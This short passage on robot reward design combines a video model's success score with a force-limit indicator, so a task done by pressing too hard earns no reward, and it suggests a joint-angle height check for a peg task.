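The two can work together. If $m$ is a video model's success score from 0 to 1, a designer could use

$$r = m \times \mathbb{1}[F_{\max} \le F_{\text{limit}}]$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the largest force measured during the episode and the bracket equals 1 only if it stays within the limit. An arm that completes the task by pressing too hard then earns nothing, however good the video looks. For a peg, the designer could add a check on the hand's height, calculated from the joint angles, provided that the peg doesn't slip in the fingers.
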